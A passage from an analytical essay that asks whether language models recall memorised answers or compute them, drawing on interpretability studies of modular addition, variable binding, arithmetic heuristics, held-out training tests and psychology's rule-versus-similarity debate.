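The extra factor at the front depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 5 + 4 on circle 1 of the seven-hour clock, it is 0.90, which makes little difference. For 5 + 1 it is only 0.22, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't distinguish the two pairs. Extra circles make up for this weakness. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied got 32.8% of sums right using one circle and 91.4% using three.

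Later work suggests that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalysed the published networks and trained hundreds more. Both types arranged pairs of numbers in the same disc, the Pizza arrangement, and the Clock arrangement did not arise naturally. Describing a network as turning a clock hand is therefore probably a simplification. Deleting frequencies could hardly have revealed this, because both methods need them. The correction does not support the compilation reply, since neither method stores any sums.

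### One network, two mechanisms

For about the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised its example sums and failed on new ones. From then until about epoch 9,400, the circles developed while its test results hardly changed. Over the next 4,600 epochs, the memorised solution faded and the network suddenly became good at unseen sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, because the circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never grokked.

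The general solution develops gradually during the delay. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised solution hides it until cleanup. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which networks scored 0.40% even though their internal angles were already related in nearly the right way. An idealised model built from those angles scored 95.8%. The idealisation supplied some of the algorithm, so the angles don't account for all of that score, but they must have contained most of what was missing from the networks' answers.

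This history is a problem for the compilation reply. At epoch 1,400 the network answers from memory, and by epoch 14,000 it mostly doesn't. Nanda and colleagues measured the change by deleting the five key frequencies and testing the network on its training sums. The deletion made little difference early in training but did serious damage later. The same data produced both mechanisms in the same network, so someone who calls both of them retrieval because they came from the data has no way to describe what changed.

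The network's size doesn't rule out a table, since by Morris and colleagues' estimate of storage capacity, its roughly 227,000 weights could hold all 12,769 sums nine times over. But a table copied from the training examples would lack the 70% of sums left out of training. Blending similar examples wouldn't fill the gaps. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the examples most like 5 + 4 are other sums with 5 in first place or 4 in second, and all of those have different answers. The reversed sum, 4 + 5, has the right answer, but it is in the training data only about 30% of the time.

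The network has to store each number's position on each circle, which takes 113 × 5 = 565 angles. Every sum uses these same angles, much as the sentences in Evans's language share their 20 words. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the number of circles has to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, whereas a table grows with the square of the modulus.

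A defender of the retrieval view can fairly say that looking up an angle is retrieval and that training fixed the angles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) supports part of this by tracing how the distribution of training sums pushes gradient descent towards waves. But the outcome doesn't depend only on the data. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one wins. The mechanism is still a procedure for adding, though a narrow one. It can't add modulo 114, and it works less well when whole regions of the table are withheld instead of scattered sums.

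### Following variables through a program

A variable in a computer program is a name that stands for a value. If a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, finding the value of z means following the chain back to 8. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to do this. Each program had sixteen assignments followed by a question about one variable. The chain to the answer was one to four steps long, and other chains served as distractors. The training set contained 450,000 programs, and the network had no earlier training on language or code.

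The network's accuracy rose in stages. For the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer should be a digit, and got about 12% right. Then it jumped to 56% by using shortcuts, mainly answering with the number on the first line. This often worked because the program generator tended to put the start of a long chain near the top. Much later, accuracy rose to 99%, and it ended above 99.9% on programs held out of training. Runs with six different random seeds all went through these stages.

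A network this size could not store a table of all possible programs. Even if every line only assigned a digit to a new letter, there would be more than 10³⁶ of them. Finding a similar program wouldn't help much either, because changing one digit can change the answer even when the other fifteen lines stay the same.

Wu and colleagues traced the mechanism by copying the network's internal numbers from one run into another. They ran the network on a program, then on a version whose chain started with a different digit, say 3 instead of 8. They then replaced the first run's numbers at one position and layer with those from the second. If the network now answered 3, that position must have been carrying the value.

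In the programs where the shortcuts fail, attention heads (the components that copy information between positions in the text) moved the value along the chain. It went from the 8 to the b in q = b, then to the q in z = q, and finally to the question. One head handled both the second and third steps, which suggests the network uses the same representation at different points in the chain. Wu and colleagues also found 10 directions that carried the number and 26 that carried the variable's name. Swapping only those directions had the predicted effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

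An intervention that makes a network give the particular wrong answer a theory predicts is stronger evidence for that theory than ordinary ablation, because many kinds of damage will make a network fail but few will produce that answer.

The mechanism also followed chains of up to 13 steps, although the training examples had no more than four, provided the answer wasn't on the first two lines. Wu and colleagues trained another network without 10% of the pairings of variables and numbers, and it performed just as well.

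The exception for early lines is the strongest support for the retrieval view. The network kept its first-line shortcut and learned the general method on top of it, which takes over when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Whenever the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A defender of the retrieval view can correctly say that a statistical quirk of the training data left a habit that fails outside that data. Still, "give the number on line 1" is a bad procedure, much like a child's faulty rule for subtraction, rather than a remembered answer.

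The network does retrieve the 8, as a defender might point out, but it takes it from the program it is given. The training data does not specify what z equals in a new program.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, show both kinds of work in one network. They trained a small transformer on problems such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, with addition modulo 59. They removed about 30% of the possible sums from the training data in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing whenever c was 1. The network got 99.4% of the missing sums right.

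An attention mechanism in the network fetches the values of the variables. It is a variant of the induction head, a common circuit that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a token. A separate component then adds the values, using waves like those in the network of Nanda and colleagues. It adds the same way whether the numbers came from variables or were already in the sum. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this component and fed it every pair of numbers directly, it added 99.94% of the pairs correctly. The network therefore retrieves the values and then computes their sum, so calling the whole process retrieval would leave out the addition.

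### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text, which makes their methods harder to identify. Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024 with 8 billion weights, treats every whole number below 1,000 as a single token. Only 500,500 additions have answers in that range, so a table of them would easily fit in the model. Nobody has held any of these sums out of its training data, and many probably appear there. Researchers therefore can't rule out a table by pointing to the model's size or its success on unseen problems, and most of the evidence has to come from its internal structure.

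Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined Llama 3 8B and three other models. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the problem, and neurons in the later layers then produce the answer. A neuron here is a unit that responds to some pattern in its input and changes the scores of possible outputs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

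These neurons follow simple rules. Given 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Several rules together can identify an answer that no single rule identifies. For example, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those from 140 to 165, only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues called this arrangement a "bag of heuristics".

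To test the idea, they disabled all the neurons of one type and compared problems that fitted the rule with problems that didn't. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. For most rules, this was a larger drop than on the other problems. A partial loss makes sense if several rules support each answer. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem. In Pythia, another of the models, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

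The problems that Llama got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. This differs from how one would expect a lookup table to fail, which is by missing an entry.

From all this, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

### Waves inside the heuristics

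Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly mechanism. They studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99, including two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also examined. The models represent each number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and on a straight line that represents its overall size. Together these form a helix. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers' helices together, middle layers turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. Removing a number's helix harmed addition about as much as removing the number's whole internal representation.

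The two accounts are closer than they seem. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to a final 8 follows a wave with a period of 10. A neuron that responds to a range could be using a slower wave or the straight line. Nikankin and colleagues may have described neuron by neuron what Kantamneni and Tegmark described as a whole. (Lindsey and colleagues, as a later paper summarises them, also found separate pathways for coarse and fine numerical processing.)

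But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the models use the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. The gap matters because that step is the addition. A model could represent 27 and 15 on circles and still use something like a table to get 42. A defender of the retrieval view has the best chance of finding a stored answer in this step.

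Work from 2026 makes a lookup table less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles months, weekdays and hours. Its main finding, as described in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), is that the model uses a single base-10 adding mechanism for all three, instead of a separate one for each cycle. To find the month six months after August, a person might add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert that to February. A model that had memorised facts about the calendar could answer without using its ordinary arithmetic.

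Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. In three Llama models, a common set of neurons was important for all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

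The 97% is less impressive than it looks because many of these neurons respond to features of the result, so copying their activity may just transfer the finished answer. Also, on average only 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same classification in all three formats, although the classifications overlapped substantially. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share machinery for producing an answer, but weaker evidence that they share the machinery for working it out.

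Naganna and colleagues' classifications of neurons also help to test nearest-neighbour interpolation, which would depend on neurons that group numbers of similar size. For sums written in symbols, they counted 808 neurons that responded to digit patterns in the result, 596 that responded to its remainder, 387 that responded to its range, and 63 that responded to the ranges of both numbers being added. One neuron could count in several groups. A rule about final digits treats 8 and 998 as alike, which is useful for adding but has little to do with finding a nearby example.

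*Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on the mistakes models make in sums of around ten digits. There are too many such sums to store in any table. The errors tended to be off by one, because noise pushed an internal signal for the carry across the boundary between two digits. We'd expect such errors from a slightly unreliable version of column addition. The review also covers evidence that models use different circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token.

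### Is a heuristic a memory?

Nikankin and colleagues call their heuristics memorised rules. Kambhampati's talk of mixing and matching fits this finding best, because the rules are numerous, inexact and specialised, and the model combines whichever ones apply to the problem. A defender of the approximate retrieval view could say that this is what the view always meant, and would then not need the compilation reply.

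However, the rules about numbers that the model combines are not pieces of its training text. Few web pages are likely to have stated that a result lies between 150 and 180. The rules don't contain the answer to 226 − 68 either. The model finds it by adding up their effects on the scores of possible answers. The modular network's last step works the same way. Each circle raises the scores of many answers, and one answer stands out only when the scores are added together. If adding up partial clues is retrieval, then so is the modular network's addition on circles, and the word no longer distinguishes that method from the memorised sums it replaced.

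A bag of heuristics is therefore best understood as a rough kind of computation that reuses a large, untidy set of unit rules across many inputs. For the small sums that Nikankin and colleagues studied, no one has shown that these rules produce answers the model hasn't stored. The model may well have stored some of those sums as single facts and use the rules for the rest. To find out how much the rules can do without memorised answers, researchers need problems that they know were not in the model's training data.

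## Tests that leave training examples out

Researchers who train a network themselves can ensure that a problem is new to it by leaving that problem and similar ones out of the training data. This suggests a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. A network that answers by relying on similar cases should fail without them, while one that has learned the rule should do just as well.

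Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on arithmetic in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They call the two possibilities case-based and rule-based reasoning and define both by behaviour. They call a model's reasoning case-based if removing certain training examples makes it much less accurate on certain questions. They add that they don't mean a program that fetches similar cases from a database.

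### A hole in the addition table

Hu and colleagues used five tasks: adding two numbers below 100, adding on a clock with 113 hours, adding in base 9, working out a + 2b + 3, and finding how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm from the number of heads and legs. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When they trained it on a random 70% of the examples, it got all the others right.

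They then withheld a solid block of examples instead. For ordinary addition, the block was every sum in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, or 441 of the 10,000 sums. GPT-2 now had more training examples than before, and each number from 40 to 60 still appeared in many of them, paired with numbers outside that range. But it got only the sums near the edges of the block right and failed on those in the middle. Accuracy dropped sharply in all five tasks.

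The holes persisted when Hu and colleagues moved the square, when they used numbers up to 500 with a larger square to match, and when they rebalanced the training data so every number appeared equally often. A hole disappeared only when they shrank the square to a width of ten, which left every withheld sum close to some training sum. They concluded that the models rely on surrounding cases.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 had not learned to add, but it fits nearest-neighbour interpolation less well than it seems to. For 50 + 50, in the centre of the hole, the nearest training sums on either side are 39 + 50 = 89 and 61 + 50 = 111, which average to the correct answer, 100. Addition is so regular that interpolating between answers from opposite sides of the square would give the correct sum everywhere in the hole. Copying the closest stored answer would fail at the edges too, since 40 +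 50 isn't 89. GPT-2 chooses tokens instead of averaging numbers, so it might rely on neighbours in some looser way, but we can't tell how from the shape of the hole.

### Where the errors fall

Hu and colleagues also trained models to write out the steps of column addition before the answer, a technique called a scratchpad. The hole then split into two triangles. The model could solve 42 + 43, but not 47 + 48 or 57 + 58.

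The reason is that 47 + 48 needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. That step never appeared in the training data, because every sum of two numbers in the forties was inside the excluded square and the units column never receives a carry. The same is true of the 5 + 5 + 1 in 57 + 58. Leaving out the square removed four of the 200 unit rules of column addition: 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 and 5 + 5, each with a carry.

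Hu and colleagues say that the model still only recites steps it has seen. That seems right about the steps, but a model that solves 42 + 43 by combining remembered steps is computing the sum, as a pupil does. They also require that a fair test leave the training data with everything needed to learn the rule, and for this method the square didn't. (A person would presumably get 4 + 4 + 1 by adding one to 8, so the model did lack something more basic. Nor do missing unit rules explain every error. A square ten wide removes none of them, and the scratchpad models still did worse on it than models that answered directly.)

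The errors of a larger model, Llama-2-7B, support the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues trained it from scratch on sums in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 388 is 400. They withheld a block of sums from the training data. The model correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388, but it gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400, and 501 instead of 801 for 400 + 401.

Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on closely related cases. But 400 + 388 and 400 + 400 are next to each other, deep inside the withheld block, so distance from the training data can't explain why the model got one right and the other wrong. The digits can explain it, because withholding every pair of numbers that both begin with 4 meant the model had never seen 4 + 4 in the leading column, although it had seen it in the others. It got the remaining digits right. This looks more like column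 addition, with each column's facts learned separately and one of them missing, than like a blend of nearby answers.

### Models that had already learned some arithmetic

When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 sums, there was no clear hole. The model's errors ran in diagonal bands through both the training sums and the withheld sums. It still hadn't learned a fully general method, since its accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit sums to 51% on six-digit ones. When they replaced the digits with the letters A to I, the hole came back. Pretraining had evidently given the model something that helped with sums written in digits, but it couldn't apply this to the same sums in letters.

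GPT-3.5 did better still. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on all base-9 sums of numbers below 700 except a withheld block of 18.5%. It got 97.5% of the withheld sums right, compared with 99.98% under a random split. The researchers attribute the small gap to case-based reasoning and suggest that stronger models can rely on more distant cases. For the fine-tuned Llama, they suggest they may have removed the wrong cases, and that dividing the data another way might lower accuracy on the withheld sums again.

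Both suggestions could be true, but they weaken the test. If a hole is evidence that a model depends on similar cases, 97.5% accuracy inside a large block should be evidence that it mostly doesn't. Otherwise any success can be explained by similar cases that nobody has thought to remove.

These models date from 2019 to 2023, so as measures of what language models can do, the results are now mainly of historical interest. The results are still useful for showing what such a test can establish.

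### A different network

Removing examples and retraining produces a second network without changing how the first one works. If the second network fails, we learn that this training process didn't arrive at the rule from the remaining examples, but not how the first network, trained on a random sample, got all its answers right.

Removing a training example can change a prediction even when the program calculated it, as the line fitted to (1, 2) and (2, 4) shows. The original program answers an input of 100 by multiplying. If we take away (2, 4), infinitely many lines pass through the remaining point, and a refitted program could give almost any answer for 100.

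The most interesting case is clock arithmetic, where other researchers had found a learned algorithm by looking inside the network. Hu and colleagues trained five small transformers to add on a 59-hour clock, using the settings from one of those studies. Accuracy was perfect with a random split, but when a block of about 8% of the sums was withheld, the networks gave wrong answers in parts of that block. Hu and colleagues conclude that even learning such an algorithm depends on seeing similar cases. That may well be true, but a network that needed many cases to form the circles isn't looking up those cases when it uses the circles to add. They did not look inside the five networks, so we don't know whether the networks failed to form the circles or formed distorted ones.

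It's also unclear in what sense the missing sums were similar, since these networks too receive numbers as arbitrary symbols. The only similarity visible in the input is a shared number, and the withheld sums still shared numbers with almost as many training sums as they would have under a random split. For example, 29 + 30 shares its first number with 42 training sums, compared with about 47 when 80% of the sums are chosen at random.

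*FANformer* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct reason to treat a hole as a sign that the model didn't find the rule. They repeated the square test on OLMo-1B, an open language model, and on a model of similar size and design whose main difference was that its attention components could use sines and cosines of their inputs. They fine-tuned both on clock addition and on computing a + 2b + 3. Both models got almost every training example right, but OLMo had a hole where its accuracy fell nearly to zero, while the modified model had no obvious hole. Both had the same fine-tuning examples, so the missing cases alone can't explain OLMo's failure. The modification made the rule easier to find because it suits periodic tasks such as clock arithmetic.

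### How many examples a rule takes

A network can need many examples to learn a rule that is simple to state. Column addition has few unit rules, but *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) notes that networks often need much more than a few hundred examples to learn it, even when the new sums have the same format as the training examples. In the paper's experiments, on tables of a million number pairs, a change to the network's design produced better results from less data.

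Sometimes a network even loses a rule when researchers add data. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes transformers that learned two rules at once. Given 30% of the examples for one rule and none for the other, a network generalised to the first rule's unseen examples. When the researchers added 5% of the second rule's examples, it failed on them. Adding more of the second rule's examples could help, and could even let a network generalise from otherwise insufficient data on the first. The researchers hadn't removed any of the first rule's examples when the network failed, so the failure must have come from how the two tasks competed during training.

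Some tests withhold a whole rule. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) reports that a model completed visual patterns with about 93% accuracy when they followed rules from its training, but only 47% when they followed a new rule. The study suggests that the model memorised patterns instead of reasoning abstractly. But a model that had learned a separate, fully general procedure for each training rule would fail in the same way, because it would have no procedure for the new one.

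The test is more informative when a network passes it, because a larger withheld region leaves fewer similar training examples that could explain the success. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a network that was trained on chains that took at most four steps to follow and generalised to chains of up to eleven steps. The network learned to follow the chain step by step, although the paper's theory shows that far less efficient methods could also have solved the task.

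### Giving the model the rule

If models fail because they don't find the rule, researchers can try supplying it. Hu and colleagues put a short Python program for column addition into the prompt and trained models to quote each line as they applied it and write down how the variables changed. They call this rule-following fine-tuning. The training sums had one to five digits.

After training on only 100 sums, GPT-3.5 added twelve-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Llama-2-7B, which had far more training examples, reached 91.1% on nine-digit sums, compared with under 40% for a model trained to write ordinary scratchpad steps. Llama always chose the right line of the program to apply next. Its mistakes were usually in carrying out the line, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one.

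Those slips are hard to describe as failures to find a similar case. They resemble the errors of someone following correct instructions carelessly, and they became more common as the numbers got longer. The experiment shows that a model can apply a stated rule well beyond the lengths it practised. It doesn't show that the models had learned to add without help, because they worked through the calculation in written steps. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference as long as the model still quoted each line in its working, which mattered much more.

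*Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether rule following carries over between tasks. The group trained Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 76 tasks, mostly programming exercises, with the rules written out. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve new tasks, using problems of lengths 1 to 5, and tested them on lengths 6 to 30. These models did much better than models trained only on the new task. The gain can't have come from similar answers to the new tasks, since the earlier training had excluded them, though the old and new tasks shared elements such as loops. Hu, Kang and colleagues still describe language models as tending to imitate similar training cases, and leave open whether the algorithms found in small networks also form in large ones trained on many tasks.

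### Green circles and purple diamonds

A test from the psychology of categories compares the same two ways of generalising with far simpler rules. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) give the example of someone learning two made-up words. A green diamond is a "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle are both "feps". The learner must then decide whether a green circle is a dax or a fep.

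Someone looking for a rule will notice that a diamond can be a dax or a fep, conclude that only colour matters, and call the green circle a dax. Someone who compares the green circle with the examples will find that it has the same colour as the dax and the same shape as a fep, so they will have no reason to prefer either word. Dasgupta and colleagues call this partial exposure because the learner has seen circles, but only purple ones.

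They compare it with two other sets of training examples:

| Condition | Training examples | Answer from the rule | Answer from similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond is a dax, purple circle is a fep | Could be either | Could be either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond is a dax, purple diamond is a fep | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Both diamonds, and purple circle is a fep | Dax | Could be either |

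The cue-conflict condition shows whether a learner finds colour or shape easier to use. The zero-shot condition shows whether it can handle a shape it has never seen. A learner's reliance on examples is its accuracy on green circles in the zero-shot condition minus its accuracy on them after partial exposure. This difference should be zero for a learner that uses a rule, because the purple circle gives it no reason to change the rule.

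Dasgupta and colleagues checked the measure on methods whose workings they knew. A simple linear classifier scored zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to its training examples and is closely related to a kernel machine, scored high. Small neural networks scored in between.

Dasgupta and colleagues then trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". The network judged reviews containing the word with 84% accuracy when no training review contained it. Accuracy fell to 30% when the word appeared in training only in reviews with the opposite verdict. Reliance on similar examples can't explain the whole drop, because a network comparing a review with two equally similar examples should be right half the time. The network was also partly following a bad rule about the word "film",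 which was easier to learn than the sentiment. The two biases, towards similar examples and towards easier features, also overlapped in networks that classified photographs of faces, but some reliance on examples remained after the researchers allowed for which feature was easier.

A result from the face data reverses the logic of the square test. When the researchers removed all blond women from the training data of a network that had to recognise men, its accuracy on blond men rose from 60% to 75%. So removing examples similar to the question doesn't always hurt a learner that relies on examples. The effect depends on whether those examples were leading it towards the right answer or the wrong one.

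### Weights and prompts

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers the partial-exposure test in two ways. In the first, the network learned the categories during training, which stored them in its weights. In the second, it had learned only how to use labelled examples in general, and the examples for this test appeared in its prompt.

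The network always followed the rule when it relied on its weights. When it relied on the prompt, it chose the two labels about equally often, as it would if it were comparing the new item with each example.

This fits poorly with the approximate retrieval view, which is about what models take from training. The network had turned its training examples into a rule, and it made comparisons only with examples in its prompt.

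Chan and colleagues found that the contrast varies with a model's size and training. A language model with 70 billion weights generalized from examples in its prompt in a partly rule-like way, while one with a billion weights hardly did so. Small transformers also came to generalize from the prompt by rule after training on sequences where only a rule gave the right answer. So a model learns how to use examples. Hu and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-3.5, which could rarely add in base 9 without worked examples. Ten examples that closely resembled the question helped it much more than ten random ones.

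Hu and colleagues find that transformers generalise from their weights by relying on cases, while Chan and colleagues find that they use a rule, but the two groups set different tasks. In partial exposure, the rule is to use one feature and ignore the other. Addition problems have no feature to ignore, and the network has to discover how two numbers combine, including every carry. A network could easily learn the first task and fail at the second. Chan and colleagues also made their two features equally easy to learn, whereas in the film reviews the irrelevant one was easier. That difference, along with the type of network used, may explain why training on reviews led to example-like behaviour and training on artificial items didn't.

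Later work on a large model complicates the contrast further. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, some with nonsense words. After fine-tuning on descriptions of fictional celebrities that always gave the name first, the model almost never chose the right name when given the description. It was nearly perfect when the same descriptions were in its prompt instead. Prompting also gave better results than fine-tuning for simple logical inferences and, in preliminary tests, for new combinations of steps from an invented mathematical procedure.

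This is some of the better evidence for the retrieval view of facts that a model picks up in fine-tuning. The model behaves as though it had stored an entry that it can look up by name but not by description. But fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge. Reversals also improved greatly when Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the training text and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Facts and procedures may be stored in the weights in different forms, so evidence that a fact is stored as an entry doesn't show how the model does addition.

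### Models that nobody outside can retrain

Few researchers can retrain a commercial model without some of its data. Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if a training example were missing, but they measure how much the answer depends on examples rather than how the model uses them. Researchers can also test models on new questions. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) used stories about people who break the wording or the purpose of a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs. The original stories had been online before the models' training ended, so a model might have seen them with their results. The researchers therefore wrote new stories and tested both people and models on them. People's judgements changed in unexpected ways with the new stories, and the models' judgements changed in similar ways.

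This result is hard to explain as recall of the published study, because a model relying on that study would have reproduced the old pattern. But the result rules out less than the square test does, because the new stories closely resemble the old ones and a model's training data will include text about many other bans on dogs.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that when language models learned logical rules from examples, their progress closely matched the course of human learning. Like people, the models learned some kinds of rule better than others. If this unevenness showed that a model only compares cases, it would show the same about people.

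### Can anyone tell rules from similarity?

Psychologists have argued about this for decades. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, begin with a reason for pessimism, which is that each idea can imitate the other. A procedure for measuring similarity is itself a kind of rule. And given any rule R, we can define the difference between two inputs as

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise

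If R is addition, then 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 count as perfectly similar because both give 7, so a system that adds appears to be answering by similarity.

They avoid this problem by asking how a system matches a new item to what it has stored. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it's a dog" covers only a few properties, and a new animal either has them or doesn't. In a similarity comparison, the stored item is as detailed as the new one, and the match can be partial. Real similarity also comes in degrees and is greatest between identical things, which rules out the trick with D.

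This has a surprising consequence for neural networks. Hahn and Chater argue that standard networks use neither rules nor similarity, because they don't match the input with anything stored. They keep no past inputs, and numbers flow through the weights without anything being compared. Similar inputs do tend to give similar outputs, but then similar rocks make similar splashes, and the water isn't comparing rocks. (They were writing about the networks of the 1990s. A transformer's attention does compare one part of the prompt with another, which may be why example-like behaviour appears there so readily.)

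If Hahn and Chater are right, evidence against rules isn't necessarily evidence for similarity, or vice versa. People who learn to hold a button down for longer when they see a larger shape can extend this to shapes larger than any they practised with. Hahn and Chater consider this strong evidence against comparison with stored examples, but not proof of a rule, since a very simple network could do the same. Similarly, a hole in a network's addition table counts against a general rule for addition, but the network may have been using neither a rule nor comparison with stored examples.

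They also suggest looking at errors, since a misremembered example should cause wrong answers only on items close to it, unlike a faulty rule. Llama gave 500, 501, 502 and 503 as the answers to four sums in a row, and it usually failed when both numbers began with 4. This pattern fits a faulty or missing rule better than a lost example.

Other psychologists have argued that rules and similarity are not fundamentally distinct. One proposal is that a judgement is rule-based when it depends on a few of an object's properties and similarity-based when it depends on most of them, with no sharp line between. Dasgupta and colleagues adopt much the same idea. Tenenbaum argued that both are special cases of Bayesian inference, which weighs possible explanations by how probable the evidence makes them. He allowed that the distinction might still help describe the steps a mind actually takes.

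Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that counting properties treats a consequence of using rules as the definition of a rule. The same objection applies to defining case-based reasoning by a drop in accuracy after removing examples. Hu and colleagues say they are describing behaviour, so their definition causes no problem in their own work. But a defender of the compilation reply can't cite the drops in accuracy they found as proof that networks retrieve, because "case-based" in that paper means only that the answers depended on which examples were in the training data.

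## Fetching a stored program and running it

Program retrieval is the weaker claim that a model fetches a stored procedure and runs it on the new input. The AI researcher François Chollet described models this way in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023). A defender of this claim can accept that language models contain procedures, including the circuits for adding and for following variables.

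### A database of programs

Chollet begins with word2vec, a system that researchers at Google built in 2013. It gave each word a vector, which is a list of numbers, and placed words that often occur together close to each other. The researchers found that they could do arithmetic with these vectors:

V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) ≈ V(queen)

The difference V(woman) − V(man) works as a small function that turns male nouns into female ones, and another vector turns singulars into plurals. Nobody had trained the system to do either. Chollet thinks language models learn functions as a by-product in much the same way, but their many layers let them hold far more complicated ones. He calls these vector programs and says a model contains millions of them.

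He therefore compares a language model to a database that holds programs as well as facts. Unlike an ordinary database, the model doesn't keep items in separate slots, and a point between two stored items gives something in between. Users can therefore retrieve things that training didn't store, though some of them will be false or meaningless.

Suppose a user asks a model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare. On Chollet's account, "rewrite this in the style of" is a program key that picks out one of the model's stored programs. The model then runs that program on two inputs, "Shakespeare" and the original poem, to produce the new poem. Asking it to "lyrically rephrase" the poem would pick out a nearby program that behaves slightly differently, which is why trying several wordings can help.

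Chollet offers this only as a mental model, and it doesn't settle which parts of a prompt are the key and which are the input. He counts "Shakespeare" as an input, so one restyling program serves every author. But a language model might have a separate program for each author, with "Shakespeare" as part of the key. Evans's two speakers differ in the same way, since one has 100 separate sentences and the other has 20 reusable words. A model with one general program should be able to imitate an unknown author from a few pages in the prompt, while a model with a program for each famous author might not.

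### Recalling, selecting and executing

When people say that a model retrieves, they could mean that it recalls an answer, selects a procedure or executes that procedure on new input. Recalling and selecting are retrieval in the ordinary sense, because the answer or procedure was already stored. Executing a procedure is different. When a model rewrites a user's poem in Shakespearean style, for example, the new version wasn't stored, and it changes if the user changes a line of the original.

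We already distinguish between retrieving a procedure and running it, for both people and computers. A pupil doing long division remembers the method but has to work out the answer. When someone sorts a column in a spreadsheet, the computer finds and loads its sorting routine, then runs it. A programmer might say that the computer retrieved the routine, but not that it retrieved the sorted column. If everything that followed the selection of a stored procedure counted as retrieval, almost nothing computers do would count as computation.

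Choosing the right program can still be the hard part. A student who knows every formula on the syllabus may fail an exam by picking the wrong ones, and a model could fail in the same way. It is reasonable to describe that mistake as a failure of program retrieval, but that doesn't make the calculation that follows an act of memory.

"Fetching" is also a loose description of what happens in a network. A computer copies a program from disk into working memory, whereas a network's weights stay where they are and the prompt affects which components become active. In the network that Exoo and colleagues trained to add the values of variables, attention brings the numbers to the adding component, which stays in place, so the network fetches its inputs more literally than it fetches its program.

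### What program retrieval denies

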